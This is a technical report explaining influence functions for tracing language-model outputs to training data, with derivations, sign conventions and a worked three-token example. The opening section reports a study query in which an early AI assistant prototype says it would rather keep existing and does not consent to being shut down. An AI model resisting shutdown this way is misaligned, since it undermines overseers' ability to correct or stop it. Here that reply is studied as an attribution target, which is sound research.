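# Influence of a training sequence on a query, measured through a differentiable loss

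## What does it mean for a training sequence to influence a query?

An influence function, a tool from statistics, estimates how a fitted model would change if one item of its data counted slightly more or slightly less. For a language model, the items are texts, and the estimate becomes a score for how far a training text pushed the model towards or away from a particular piece of output. Researchers use these scores to trace a behaviour back to its sources, in a field called training data attribution.

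*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) includes an exchange labelled "shutdown", in which a person tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks whether it consents to being shut down. The assistant, an early prototype of Anthropic's Claude according to Grosse's talk *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions* (2023), replies that it would prefer to go on existing and learning, and does not consent. Grosse and colleagues looked for the training texts that made this reply more likely. If the model had spliced the reply together from passages in its training data, the most influential texts should express nearly identical thoughts, according to Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023). Texts that share only a theme with the reply would suggest that the model had learned something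 more abstract. For the largest model in the study, the top-ranked text was a scene from a science-fiction novel featuring the ship's computer Hal.

The query is the whole exchange. The person's words are the prompt, the assistant's reply is the completion, and influence is measured only on the completion's probability. The prototype had gone through fine-tuning, a later stage of training that turns a general text predictor into an assistant, but Grosse and colleagues computed influences on pretrained models, which have had only the first and largest stage. So they were asking which pretraining texts make a pretrained model more likely to produce this reply, which is not quite the same as asking why the prototype gave it.

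### Loss, gradient and Hessian

A language model of this kind predicts the next token, a word or a fragment of one, from the tokens so far. It does this by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary. To write, it draws a token from those probabilities, appends it and predicts again. Training runs the same prediction over existing text and adjusts the model to give more probability to the token that actually comes next.

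The quantity that training pushes down is the autoregressive cross-entropy. For a sequence $z$ of $T$ tokens it is

$$L(z,\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(z_t \mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1};\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. In general, cross-entropy compares two probability distributions and has a term for every token in the vocabulary. Here the correct distribution puts 1 on the actual next token and 0 on the rest, so all the terms but one vanish, as lecture slides from Vassar College (2025) work out. What remains is minus the log probability of the right token. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

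For example, a toy model with a vocabulary of three words, a, b and c, ignores context and always gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, because they made up 500, 300 and 200 of the 1,000 tokens in its training text. The sequence "a b c" has a loss of 0.69 + 1.20 + 1.61 = 3.51 nats, and "a a a" has a loss of 2.08 nats. A token to which a model gave probability 1 would add nothing to the loss, and a token with probability 0.01 would add 4.6 nats.

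Real models, unlike this one, use the preceding tokens for every prediction, and they have far more parameters. The models that Grosse and colleagues studied had between 810 million and 52 billion. The gradient of a loss is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Training takes many small steps in the direction opposite to the gradient. Every text has its own gradient, because training on each one would change the parameters slightly differently.

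The Hessian is the second derivative of the average training loss. It is a table with a row and a column for each parameter, and it describes the loss's curvature, or how the gradient changes as the parameters change. Moving the trained parameters even a short way in a sharply curved direction makes the model noticeably worse on its training data, while moving them a long way in a flat direction has almost no effect. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the table has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, which makes it far too large to write down, let alone invert.

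### Training again with one text more or less

In the plain sense, a training text's influence on a reply is counterfactual. It is how much the reply's probability would change if the model were retrained without the text. Statisticians call this procedure leave-one-out retraining, and *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) treats it as the gold-standard definition of a training example's influence. Grosse and colleagues instead ask what would happen if the text, or a second copy of it, were added to the training data.

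Training the toy model amounts to counting, so anyone can run the experiment and see that influence can be positive or negative. Removing one b from the training text lowers the probability of b to 299/999, which raises the loss on b by 0.00234 nats. Adding one b instead raises the probability to 301/1001, which lowers the loss by 0.00233 nats. Adding an a raises the loss on b by 0.0010 nats, because the extra probability for a has to come from the other two words.

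The experiment is impractical for a large model. Grosse and colleagues put the cost of pretraining in the millions of dollars for models of that time. By Grosse's account, their searches needed to cover about 10 million sequences, a small part of the corpus. Retraining once for each of those sequences would cost more than ten trillion dollars.

Retraining without the sequence would also give a noisy answer. Two runs on identical data produce somewhat different models if the starting parameters or the order of the texts differ, and the effect of one sequence among many millions is very small compared with that variation. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) lists this sensitivity to the randomness of retraining among the reasons to doubt leave-one-out as a target at all. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines influence as an average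 over that randomness, which is the sensible definition but multiplies the number of runs again.

### An infinitesimal change of weight

Influence functions avoid the retraining by estimating the effect of a much smaller change. Suppose each training text has a weight, and we vary one text's weight continuously. In a training set of $N$ texts, adding $1/N$ to the text's weight is equivalent to adding a second copy, and subtracting $1/N$ is equivalent to deleting the text. The influence function is the rate at which the best-fitting parameters change with this extra weight, measured where the extra weight is zero. Multiplying that rate by $1/N$ estimates the effect of adding a second copy, and flipping the sign estimates the effect of removing the text.

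In the toy model, the slope predicts that adding or removing one b produces changes of 0.002333 nats in opposite directions. The true changes are 0.002328 nats for adding and 0.002338 for removing, so the estimate is off by about 0.2% each way. The slope is useful in practice because it can be computed from derivatives at the model's existing parameters, without a second training run. The next section gives the derivation.

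The idea of influence predates its use in machine learning. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, studied essentially the first derivative of an estimator (any rule that turns data into a number). Hampel was working in robust statistics, where the worry was that a few odd data points might be driving a result. For example, the measurements 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 have a mean and median of 6. Adding a sixth measurement of 1,000 raises the mean to about 172 but the median only to 6.5. Hampel's derivative shows in general that a single point can have unlimited influence on a mean but only limited influence on a median.

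Jaeckel described a similar technique, the infinitesimal jackknife, in 1972, and from 1977 Cook developed methods for finding the data points that most affect a regression. The datasets were tiny by present standards. One example from Cook and Weisberg in 1980 had 24 data points and 10 parameters.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the method into modern machine learning and checked its predictions by retraining. They trained a logistic regression (a simple classifier with one best setting of its parameters) on 55,000 images of handwritten digits. They picked a test image that the model got wrong, found the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence on the loss for that image, and retrained the model without each one in turn. The predicted and actual changes in that loss matched closely.

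Another of Koh and Liang's experiments shows how the method can trace a model's errors to its training data. They trained a model to predict whether diabetic patients would be readmitted to hospital, using records of about 20,000 people. The data contained 24 children under ten, of whom 3 had been readmitted. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not, so that 3 of the remaining 4 were readmissions, and the model began to make wrong predictions for children in the test data. The cause was not clear from the model's coefficients, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one marking a patient as a child. But when they calculated influence scores for one child with a wrong prediction, the 4 children left in the training set were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

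Logistic regression is an easy case, though. Training a language model does not reach a single best setting of its parameters, so what the score measures for a language model is a separate question. The size of language models was also an obstacle. Before 2023, the largest models anyone had applied influence functions to had about 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues applied them to models with up to 52 billion by approximating the Hessian.

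### The training loss and the query measure

An influence calculation involves two functions of the parameters. They have different roles, which is easy to miss because they are often the same kind of function.

The training loss is fixed by how the model was trained. Training set the parameters by minimising this loss, so it determines how they would shift if one training text had more weight. The training text's gradient and the Hessian are both computed from it. For a pretrained language model, this loss is the autoregressive cross-entropy.

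The investigator chooses the query measure, written $f(\theta)$, which is the number whose change they want to know about. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) treats this choice as a separate question, "what to attribute", and notes that the methods for computing influence typically work with any answer to it. The derivation in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) also places no restriction on the kind of measure, though the paper adds that some choices work better than others in practice. The measure must be a single number that depends on the parameters, and it must be differentiable, as *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) states explicitly.

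Requiring a differentiable measure rules out much of what people most want to ask about, including accuracy. Suppose the measure for the toy model is 1 if a is the most probable word and 0 otherwise. It equals 1 now, and adding or removing any single token leaves it at 1, since b would need 200 more occurrences to tie with a. The slope is therefore zero, and every training token gets an influence score of zero, even though each one shifts the probabilities. At the point where b overtakes a, the measure jumps and has no slope.

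The same problem arises when someone reads one reply and marks whether the model refused. The probability of a refusal across all possible replies varies smoothly with the parameters, but computing it exactly requires summing over every reply the model might give. Researchers usually use a smooth proxy instead, such as the log probability of one particular refusal.

Stand-ins can work well when they closely match the original. Koh and Liang trained a classifier on a loss whose slope changes abruptly at one point, and found that influence functions badly overestimated the effect of removing training points. When they used a smoothed version of the loss in the influence calculation, without changing the trained classifier, the predicted effects had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual effects of retraining. Their smoothed loss was almost identical to the original, but the log probability of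 one fixed sentence is a much looser substitute for a tendency to refuse.

The choice of query measure also affects which training examples rank highest. Li and colleagues demonstrated this on a small image classifier for which they could compute the changes exactly. They held the training update fixed and switched only the query measure, from the loss to the logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability), and the ranking of training examples changed significantly. Because no approximation was involved, each ranking was correct for its own measure.

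For language models, the usual query measure is also cross-entropy, computed over the query's text. Deng and colleagues list it, under the name negative log-likelihood, among the common targets for such models. Li and colleagues call query loss the common default, but complain that people seldom examine whether it captures the behaviour they care about. Much of its popularity comes from convenience, since it is differentiable, any training code already computes it, and it applies to any text. For the shutdown query, Grosse and colleagues used the completion log-likelihood, $\log p(\text{completion} \mid \text{prompt})$, which is cross-entropy with the sign reversed and the prompt's tokens left out of the sum.

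Sign conventions differ. Koh and Liang report how much the query's loss rises when a training sequence gains weight, so a helpful sequence gets a negative score. Sindlinger and colleagues use the opposite sign, as does the rest of this report. A positive score therefore means that adding the training sequence lowers the query's loss, or equivalently that removing it raises the loss. Dividing the score by the number of training sequences gives the predicted drop in the query's loss, in nats, from adding one copy.

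The influence score of a training sequence on a query is the gradient of the query's loss, times the inverse Hessian of the average training loss, times the gradient of the training sequence's loss.

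## Why is the score an inner product of two gradients with an inverse Hessian between them?

An extra copy of a training text can change a query's loss only by changing the model's parameters. The training gradient measures how strongly the text pulls on the parameters, the inverse Hessian converts that pull into a parameter change, and the query gradient converts the parameter change into a change in the query's loss.

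Suppose first that the model has a single parameter $\theta$. Near its minimum $\theta^\star$, the average training loss is approximately a parabola, $\tfrac{1}{2}h(\theta-\theta^\star)^2$, where $h$ is the curvature. If one text gets extra weight $\epsilon$, and the loss on that text has slope $g$, the total slope becomes $h(\theta-\theta^\star)+\epsilon g$. This is zero at the new minimum, $\theta = \theta^\star - \epsilon g/h$. The shift changes the query's loss, which has slope $q$, by $-\epsilon\, qg/h$. The score is $qg/h$, the product of the two slopes divided by the curvature. With many parameters, the slopes become gradients, and dividing by the curvature becomes multiplying by the inverse Hessian.

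### The derivation

Write $J(\theta)$ for the average training loss over $N$ sequences and $\theta^\star$ for the parameters that minimise it. Giving one sequence $z_m$ an extra weight $\epsilon$ moves the minimum to

$$\theta^\star(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; J(\theta) + \epsilon L(z_m,\theta).$$

The gradient is zero at a minimum, so for every small $\epsilon$

$$\nabla J(\theta^\star(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\,\nabla L(z_m,\theta^\star(\epsilon)) = 0.$$

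Because the left-hand side stays at zero as $\epsilon$ varies, its derivative with respect to $\epsilon$ is zero too:

$$\left[\nabla^2 J + \epsilon\,\nabla^2 L(z_m)\right]\frac{d\theta^\star}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z_m) = 0.$$

At $\epsilon = 0$ the added sequence's own curvature drops out and $\nabla^2 J$ is the Hessian $H$, which leaves

$$\left.\frac{d\theta^\star}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z_m,\theta^\star).$$

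The minus sign is there because the parameters move downhill on the added sequence's loss. The chain rule then gives the effect on any differentiable query measure $f(\theta)$:

$$\left.\frac{df}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0} = -\nabla f(\theta^\star)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_m,\theta^\star).$$

If $f$ is the loss on a query $z_q$, the influence score is the product after the minus sign. Adding one copy of $z_m$ means setting $\epsilon = 1/N$, which changes the query's loss by about $-\text{score}/N$, while removing one copy changes it by about $+\text{score}/N$.

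Koh and Liang derive the same result differently. They replace the training loss near $\theta^\star$ with the quadratic that matches its slope and curvature, add the term for the extra text, and move to the minimum of the new quadratic. This move is a Newton step. Because the approximation is quadratic, the formula contains second derivatives but no third derivatives.

The derivation assumes that the training loss has a single minimum, that training reached it, and that $H$ has an inverse there. If there were several minima, "the new minimum" would be ambiguous. If training had stopped early, the gradient would not be zero and the second equation would already fail at $\epsilon = 0$. If the loss were flat in some direction, nothing would limit how far a pull in that direction moved the parameters. Koh and Liang avoid these problems by assuming that the parameters minimise the training loss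 and that the loss curves upwards in every direction. The implicit function theorem then guarantees that the minimum moves smoothly as $\epsilon$ changes, so the derivative exists. Large neural networks break these assumptions, and the next section discusses what the score means for them.

### Why papers print different signs

Most of the differences in sign come from whether the training text gains or loses weight, and whether the query is measured by its loss or by its log-likelihood, which is minus the loss. Changing one of these choices flips the sign, and changing both restores it.

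Koh and Liang add weight to a training example and measure the loss, so their formula has a minus sign. To find the most helpful images, they reverse the score's sign before ranking. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) follow the same convention in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*. Grosse and colleagues also add weight, and their formula has a minus sign too, but they measure the log-likelihood of the completion. Its gradient is minus the gradient of the loss, so the two minus signs cancel, and a positive score means that adding the sequence makes the completion more likely.

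Other papers reduce the training sequence's weight. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) subtracts $\epsilon L(z_m)$ from the training loss, which turns the parameter response into $+H^{-1}\nabla L(z_m)$. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* does the same for a general measure. Even with the plus sign, a positive score doesn't always mean that a text is helpful. The second paper's example of a measure is the margin of the correct answer. Removing a helpful text lowers that margin, so helpful texts get negative scores.

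Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, ask what would happen if an example were removed. They use cross-entropy as the measure and print a plus sign, which is correct for removal. But their appendix derives the formula by adding weight to an example. A minus sign appears after the first step and is missing a few lines later, with no change of definition to explain it.

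| Source | Change of weight | Query measure | Printed sign | A positive number means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Liang | add | loss | minus | adding the text raises the query's loss |
| Grosse and colleagues | add | log-likelihood | minus | adding the text lowers the query's loss |
| Bao and colleagues | remove | cross-entropy | plus | adding the text lowers the query's loss |
| Sindlinger and colleagues | remove | loss | plus | adding the text lowers the query's loss |
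| *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* | remove | any, such as a margin | plus | adding the text lowers the measure |

Papers also scale the score differently. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) writes the extra weight as $\epsilon/N$, so $\epsilon = 1$ adds one full copy of the training sequence and the derivative is $N$ times smaller. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), an earlier application to language models, gives helpful examples positive scores but rescales the scores across the training set. The rescaled scores can still rank examples, but they no longer predict a change in nats.

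From here on, the score is

$$\nabla L(z_q)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_m),$$

so helpful texts have positive scores. If the query measure is something that rises as a behaviour becomes more likely, such as a log-likelihood, then minus the measure takes the place of the query's loss, and a positive score still means more of the behaviour.

### What the inverse Hessian does

Suppose a model has two parameters and the Hessian

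$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The training loss curves sharply as parameter 1 changes and is nearly flat as parameter 2 changes. The query's gradient is $(1, 1)$, so its loss is equally sensitive to both parameters. Training sequence X has gradient $(2, 0)$ and pulls only on parameter 1. Training sequence Y has gradient $(0, 0.5)$ and pulls only on parameter 2, a quarter as hard.

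The plain dot products with the query's gradient are 2 for X and 0.5 for Y, which makes X look four times as influential. The influence scores are $1 \times 0.25 \times 2 = 0.5$ for X and $1 \times 4 \times 0.5 = 2$ for Y, so Y is four times as influential. X's gradient is four times as large as Y's, but the curvature in X's direction is sixteen times as large, so X moves its parameter only a quarter as far.

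The curvature comes from the rest of the training data. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points. If many of those points depend on the current value of parameter 1, one more text cannot shift it far without raising the loss on the others, but if few depend on parameter 2, a small gradient is enough to move it. *Steering by Influence* (2026) interprets this weighting as favouring influence specific to a concept over influence that disturbs the model's predictions broadly.

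Koh and Liang left the inverse Hessian out of the score for a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Every training 7 then appeared to help the model recognise a test image of a 7, and every training 1 appeared to hurt, because pixel values are never negative and so the dot product of two images is never negative either. The full formula showed that many training 7s hurt the model on the test 7, because the model treated them as very different from it.

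In the same classifier, the training gradient is small for images that the model already predicts confidently, since there is little left to learn from them, and large for images with a high training loss. When Koh and Liang dropped this factor but kept the inverse Hessian, they overestimated the influence of many images that had almost none.

The score can also be written as an ordinary dot product. Sindlinger and colleagues do this by first multiplying each gradient by $H^{-1/2}$, the matrix whose square is $H^{-1}$. In the example, the query's gradient becomes $(0.5, 2)$, X's becomes $(1, 0)$ and Y's becomes $(0, 1)$, so the dot products are 0.5 and 2, as before. This operation, called whitening, amounts to measuring each parameter in units that make the curvature 1 in every direction.

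Units matter because a parameter's scale is partly arbitrary. If parameter 2 were measured in units four times as large, both of its gradients would be four times as large, and Y's plain dot product with the query would rise from 0.5 to 8, even though the model and the data were unchanged. The influence score would still be 2, because the curvature would also rise by a factor of sixteen.

In practice, researchers add a small constant $\lambda$, called the damping, to every entry on the Hessian's diagonal, for reasons given in the next section. Damping mostly affects the flat directions. With $\lambda = 1$, the score for X falls from 0.5 to 0.4, while the score for Y falls from 2 to 0.4, so the two sequences tie. When $\lambda$ is above 1, X scores higher than Y. Increasing $\lambda$ weakens the curvature correction, and as $\lambda$ grows without limit, all scores shrink towards zero and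 their ranking becomes that of the plain dot products.

The score is also most sensitive to curvature errors in the flat directions. If someone estimated the curvature of parameter 2 as 0.1 instead of 0.25, Y's score would be 5 instead of 2. The same absolute error in the curvature of parameter 1 would change X's score by only about 0.02. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* reports neural network experiments that support this. They split the calculation into directions of higher and lower curvature, and the low-curvature directions were essential for accurate estimates.

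### The calculation for a three-token model

The toy model of the previous section, which gives the tokens a, b and c probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, is small enough to work through completely. It has three parameters, one logit $s_k$ for each token, and turns them into probabilities by

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{e^{s_a}+e^{s_b}+e^{s_c}}.$$

Treat each of the 1,000 training tokens as a training sequence. The gradient of the loss on a token is the vector of probabilities with 1 subtracted from that token's own entry:

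- for a, $(-0.5,\ 0.3,\ 0.2)$
- for b, $(0.5,\ -0.7,\ 0.2)$
- for c, $(0.5,\ 0.3,\ -0.8)$

Adding up 500 copies of the gradient for a, 300 for b and 200 for c gives zero in every entry, which confirms that the model is at a minimum. The Hessian has $p_k(1-p_k)$ on the diagonal and $-p_jp_k$ elsewhere:

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & -0.15 & -0.10 \\ -0.15 & 0.21 & -0.06 \\ -0.10 & -0.06 & 0.16 \end{pmatrix}.$$

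Each row sums to zero, so this matrix has no inverse. Adding the same amount to all three logits leaves every probability unchanged, so the training loss is flat in that direction. The minimum is therefore a line of parameter settings rather than a single point, and the derivation's assumptions fail even for a model this simple.

The failure is harmless here because the score does not need the whole inverse, only a vector $v$ that solves $Hv = \nabla L(z_q)$. For the query c, one solution is $(1, 1, -4)$. Subtracting 1 from every entry gives another, $(0, 0, -5)$. Both give the same score. The entries of each training gradient in this model sum to zero, so the gradients have no component in the flat direction, and adding the same amount to every entry of $v$ does not change its dot product with them.

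A matrix that produces one of these solutions is called a generalised inverse. The simplest one for this model divides each entry of a gradient by the corresponding probability. Applying it to the formula gives, for a query token with probability $p$,

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{p} - 1 & \text{if the training token is the query token} \\[4pt] -1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

| Training token | Query a | Query b | Query c |
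|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| b | −1 | 2.33 | −1 |
| c | −1 | −1 | 4 |

For the query c, adding one more c should raise $\log p$ by 4/1,000, or 0.004. Counting shows that the probability goes from 200/1,000 to 201/1,001, so the true rise in $\log p$ is 0.00399. Adding an a should lower $\log p$ by 0.001, and the true fall is 0.0009995.

The rarer a token is, the more one extra occurrence helps it, because 1 is a larger fraction of 200 than of 500. All other tokens have the same score of −1, since they affect c only by making the text one token longer. Whether the extra token is a or b, c ends up with a probability of 200/1,001. The plain dot product is −0.32 between a and c but −0.12 between b and c, which wrongly suggests that an extra a lowers c's probability almost three times as much as an extra b.

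Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) justify applying the formula to language models by claiming that cross-entropy is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction by at least some fixed amount. The three-token model is a counterexample, because its cross-entropy has a flat direction. Cross-entropy is convex in the logits, but a real network's logits are complicated functions of its parameters, so the loss need not even be convex in the parameters.

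### What follows from the formula

The score is linear in the query gradient and in the training gradient, so the influence on a sum or difference of query measures is the sum or difference of the influences on each. For the query "a b c" in the three-token model, adding one c has a score of −1 − 1 + 4 = 2, the sum of the bottom row of the table. For a language model, the influence on a completion's log-likelihood is the sum of the influences on its tokens' log-likelihoods.

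Sindlinger and colleagues divide each whitened gradient by its length so that a few texts with very large gradients don't dominate the rankings. The resulting score is a cosine similarity, which is not additive and no longer predicts a change in loss in nats.

Scores also add over training text, so Koh and Liang predict the effect of editing a training example by subtracting the original's score from the edited version's. In the toy model, changing one b to a c in the training text should raise $\log p$ for c by (4 + 1)/1,000 = 0.005, and counting gives 0.00499. The method suits text, where no change of word is infinitesimal, because the weight that moves from the old text to the new one is small however drastic the edit.

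Summing scores is less reliable for a large group, because the formula extrapolates linearly from the current model. It predicts that removing 20 of the 200 c's will lower $\log p$ for c by 0.080, and the actual drop is 0.085. It predicts that removing all 200 will lower $\log p$ by 0.8, leaving c with a probability of 0.09, but the probability actually falls to zero and the loss on c becomes infinite.

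The gradient of a training sequence is a sum over its tokens, so Grosse and colleagues split the sequence's score into a contribution from each token. They colour the text by these contributions to show which passage mattered. They warn that a token's contribution is not the effect of deleting it, because the gradient at one position also depends on earlier tokens, through the network's internal activations, and on later tokens, through the losses that position affects. The colouring also falls one token before the word being predicted. If a text is influential because the model learned to predict "George" after "President", the highlighted word is "President".

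At a minimum of the training loss, the scores of all training examples on any query add up to zero, because duplicating the entire training set would not move the minimum. In the toy model, 200 c's with a score of 4 balance 800 other tokens with a score of −1. An example's score therefore measures how much more or less it helps the query than the average example does.

When the query measure is the same loss that the model was trained on, the score is symmetric, as the table shows. Swapping the training sequence and the query doesn't change the score, because $H$ and its inverse are symmetric. If adding text X would lower the loss on text Y by a small amount, then adding Y would lower the loss on X by the same amount. The symmetry generally disappears if the query is measured another way.

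A text's score on itself, called its self-influence, cannot be negative, since an extra copy never makes a text less likely. It is large for texts that the rest of the data does little to support, such as the token c. Koh and Liang used self-influence to find labelling errors. They flipped the labels of a random 10% of the emails in a spam dataset, then checked emails in order of self-influence and corrected any wrong labels. This repaired the dataset in fewer checks than going through the emails in order of training loss.

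The last consequence is that the multiplication can start from either end, which makes a large search practical. Starting from the query, we compute $v = H^{-1}\nabla L(z_q)$ once and take its dot product with each training gradient, instead of applying the inverse Hessian to every candidate text's gradient. For the query c, $v$ is $(1, 1, -4)$, and its dot products with the gradients for a, b and c are −1, −1 and 4. Grosse and colleagues call this order one of the main computational advantages over retraining, which has to start afresh for every candidate.

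Finding $v$ does not require writing out $H$. Koh and Liang find it by minimising $\tfrac{1}{2}v^\top Hv - v^\top\nabla L(z_q)$ over $v$, which uses only products of $H$ with a vector. On a single training example, such a product takes about as long to compute as a gradient.

Searching an entire corpus still requires computing a gradient for every training sequence, which takes about as much compute as training the model did. These gradients do not depend on the query, so Grosse and colleagues share them among dozens of queries. They keep a compressed version of $v$ for each query in memory and compare each training gradient with all the compressed vectors before discarding it.

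All of this assumes a single stage of training. Bao and colleagues extend the derivation to a model that was pretrained and then fine-tuned, like the assistant that gave the shutdown reply. They treat fine-tuning as minimising the fine-tuning loss plus a penalty, of strength $\alpha$, for moving away from the pretrained parameters. An extra pretraining text shifts the pretrained parameters, and the penalty drags the fine-tuned parameters part of the way after them. Up to a constant factor, the score becomes

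$$\nabla f(\theta_{\text{ft}})^\top \,(H_{\text{ft}}+\alpha I)^{-1}\, H_{\text{pt}}^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_m,\theta_{\text{pt}}),$$

where the subscripts mark the fine-tuned and pretrained models and $I$ is the identity matrix. There is one inverse for each stage of training, and because the two gradients now come from different models, the score is no longer symmetric.

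## What does the score measure in a network that was not trained to a minimum?

Training a large language model breaks all the assumptions behind the derivation. Many settings of the parameters fit the training text equally well, so there is no single minimum whose shift the formula could describe. Developers also stop training while the loss is still falling, because more training costs money and can lead to overfitting, where the model fits the training text better but new text worse. At that point, the loss may curve downwards in some directions, which gives the Hessian negative eigenvalues.

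Negative curvature can reverse the sign of the score. With one parameter, a text's score on itself is $g^2/h$, where $g$ is the slope and $h$ is the curvature. If $g$ is 1 and $h$ is −0.5, the score is −2, as if an extra copy of the text made it less likely. The formula solves for the point where the slope is zero, and on a curve that bends downwards that point is a maximum. Adding a damping constant to the Hessian doesn't reliably help. For example, a constant of 0.51 changes the curvature to 0.01 and the score to 100.

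### The mismatch with retraining

For a few years these problems seemed to rule out the method for neural networks. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2021) compared scores with leave-one-out retraining and found that they often disagreed. How well they agreed depended on the network's width and depth, the query, the method of inverting the Hessian, and the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large parameters).

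Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, confirmed the mismatch and split it into five parts. The warm-start gap arises because retraining starts from an untrained network, whereas the formula describes a small move away from the trained one. The proximity gap comes from damping, which keeps the parameters near their present values. The non-convergence gap comes from stopping training early, because further training would change the network whichever text was missing. Linearisation error comes from following a slope instead of the true curve, and solver error comes from inverting the matrix only approximately.

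They measured these parts on networks for regression, image and language tasks, deleting 20 random training examples one at a time. The three gaps accounted for most of the mismatch on every task. In a small two-layer language model, the non-convergence gap was the largest.

Bae and colleagues call the first three parts gaps instead of errors because each reflects a different quantity, which the formula may be computing correctly. They formalized that quantity as the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), defined in the next subsection, and compared it with the scores. The table gives the correlation between predicted and measured changes in test loss for five networks trained on handwritten digits.

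| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With 20 deletions, a correlation below about 0.44 could easily be chance, so most of the retraining correlations are indistinguishable from zero. The PBRF correlations are far too high to be chance. The deleted examples were chosen at random, though, and most examples have very little effect on any particular query, so this test is harder than the one by Koh and Liang, who retrained without the examples that had the highest predicted influence.

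### The proximal Bregman response function

The PBRF describes how a network would respond to extra weight on one text if something held its predictions and parameters near their present values. Let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters at the end of training, whether or not they minimise anything. The response is

$$\hat\theta(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N D_i(\theta,\hat\theta)+\epsilon\,L(z_m,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2.$$

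The middle term is the loss on the added text, as in the original derivation. The last term is a penalty for moving the parameters, and $\lambda$ is the damping. The first term replaces the training loss with a penalty for changing the network's predictions on the training data. If $\ell_i$ is the loss on sequence $i$ as a function of the logits $s$, and $\hat s$ are the present logits, the penalty is the Bregman divergence

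$$D_i=\ell_i(s)-\ell_i(\hat s)-\nabla\ell_i(\hat s)^\top(s-\hat s).$$

This is how far the loss lies above its tangent at the current logits. For cross-entropy, it reduces to $\sum_k \hat p_k\log(\hat p_k/p_k)$ at each token position, where $\hat p$ are the current probabilities and $p$ the new ones. This sum does not depend on the true next token. Bae and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to training on the network's own predictions instead of the original labels.

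*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that both penalties are non-negative and are zero at the present parameters. When $\epsilon$ is zero, the present parameters therefore minimize the new objective even if they do not minimize the training loss. The earlier derivation then applies, with only the curvature changed.

To find the new curvature, let $U_i$ be the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the parameters, and $C_i$ the second derivative of the loss with respect to the logits. The Hessian of the ordinary training loss has two parts:

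$$H=\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_i U_i^\top C_iU_i}_{G}+\frac1N\sum_i\sum_k\frac{\partial\ell_i}{\partial s_{i,k}}\nabla^2 s_{i,k}.$$

The first part, $G$, is the Gauss-Newton Hessian. It contains the curvature of the loss but treats the logits as linear in the parameters. The second part contains the curvature of the network itself, and it can be negative. In the Bregman divergence, $\partial\ell_i/\partial s_{i,k}$ has its own present value subtracted from it, so the second part vanishes exactly at $\hat\theta$. The penalty on movement adds $\lambda$ to every diagonal entry, which gives

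$$\left.\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0}=-(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z_m,\hat\theta).$$

The influence score becomes $\nabla L(z_q)^\top(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z_m)$. Because cross-entropy is convex in the logits, $G$ has no negative eigenvalues, so $G+\lambda I$ is invertible for any positive $\lambda$. Researchers had used this matrix before 2022 as a practical substitute for the Hessian. *Steering by Influence* stresses that it gives the exact derivative for the PBRF.

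The three-token model shows the difference between the two questions. Suppose its training had stopped early, when the probabilities of a, b and c were 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 instead of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Adding one c to the data and then training to the minimum would lower the probability of c to 201/1,001, and $\log p$ for c would drop by 0.40. The extra training causes this drop. Under the PBRF with negligible damping, the new probability of c is 0.301/1.001, so $\log p$ rises by 0.0023, as it should when a c is added.

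The score of c on itself is also smaller at the early stopping point. It is 2.33, compared with 4 at the true minimum, because the model already gives c a probability of 0.3. The score describes the network as it stands when the score is computed.

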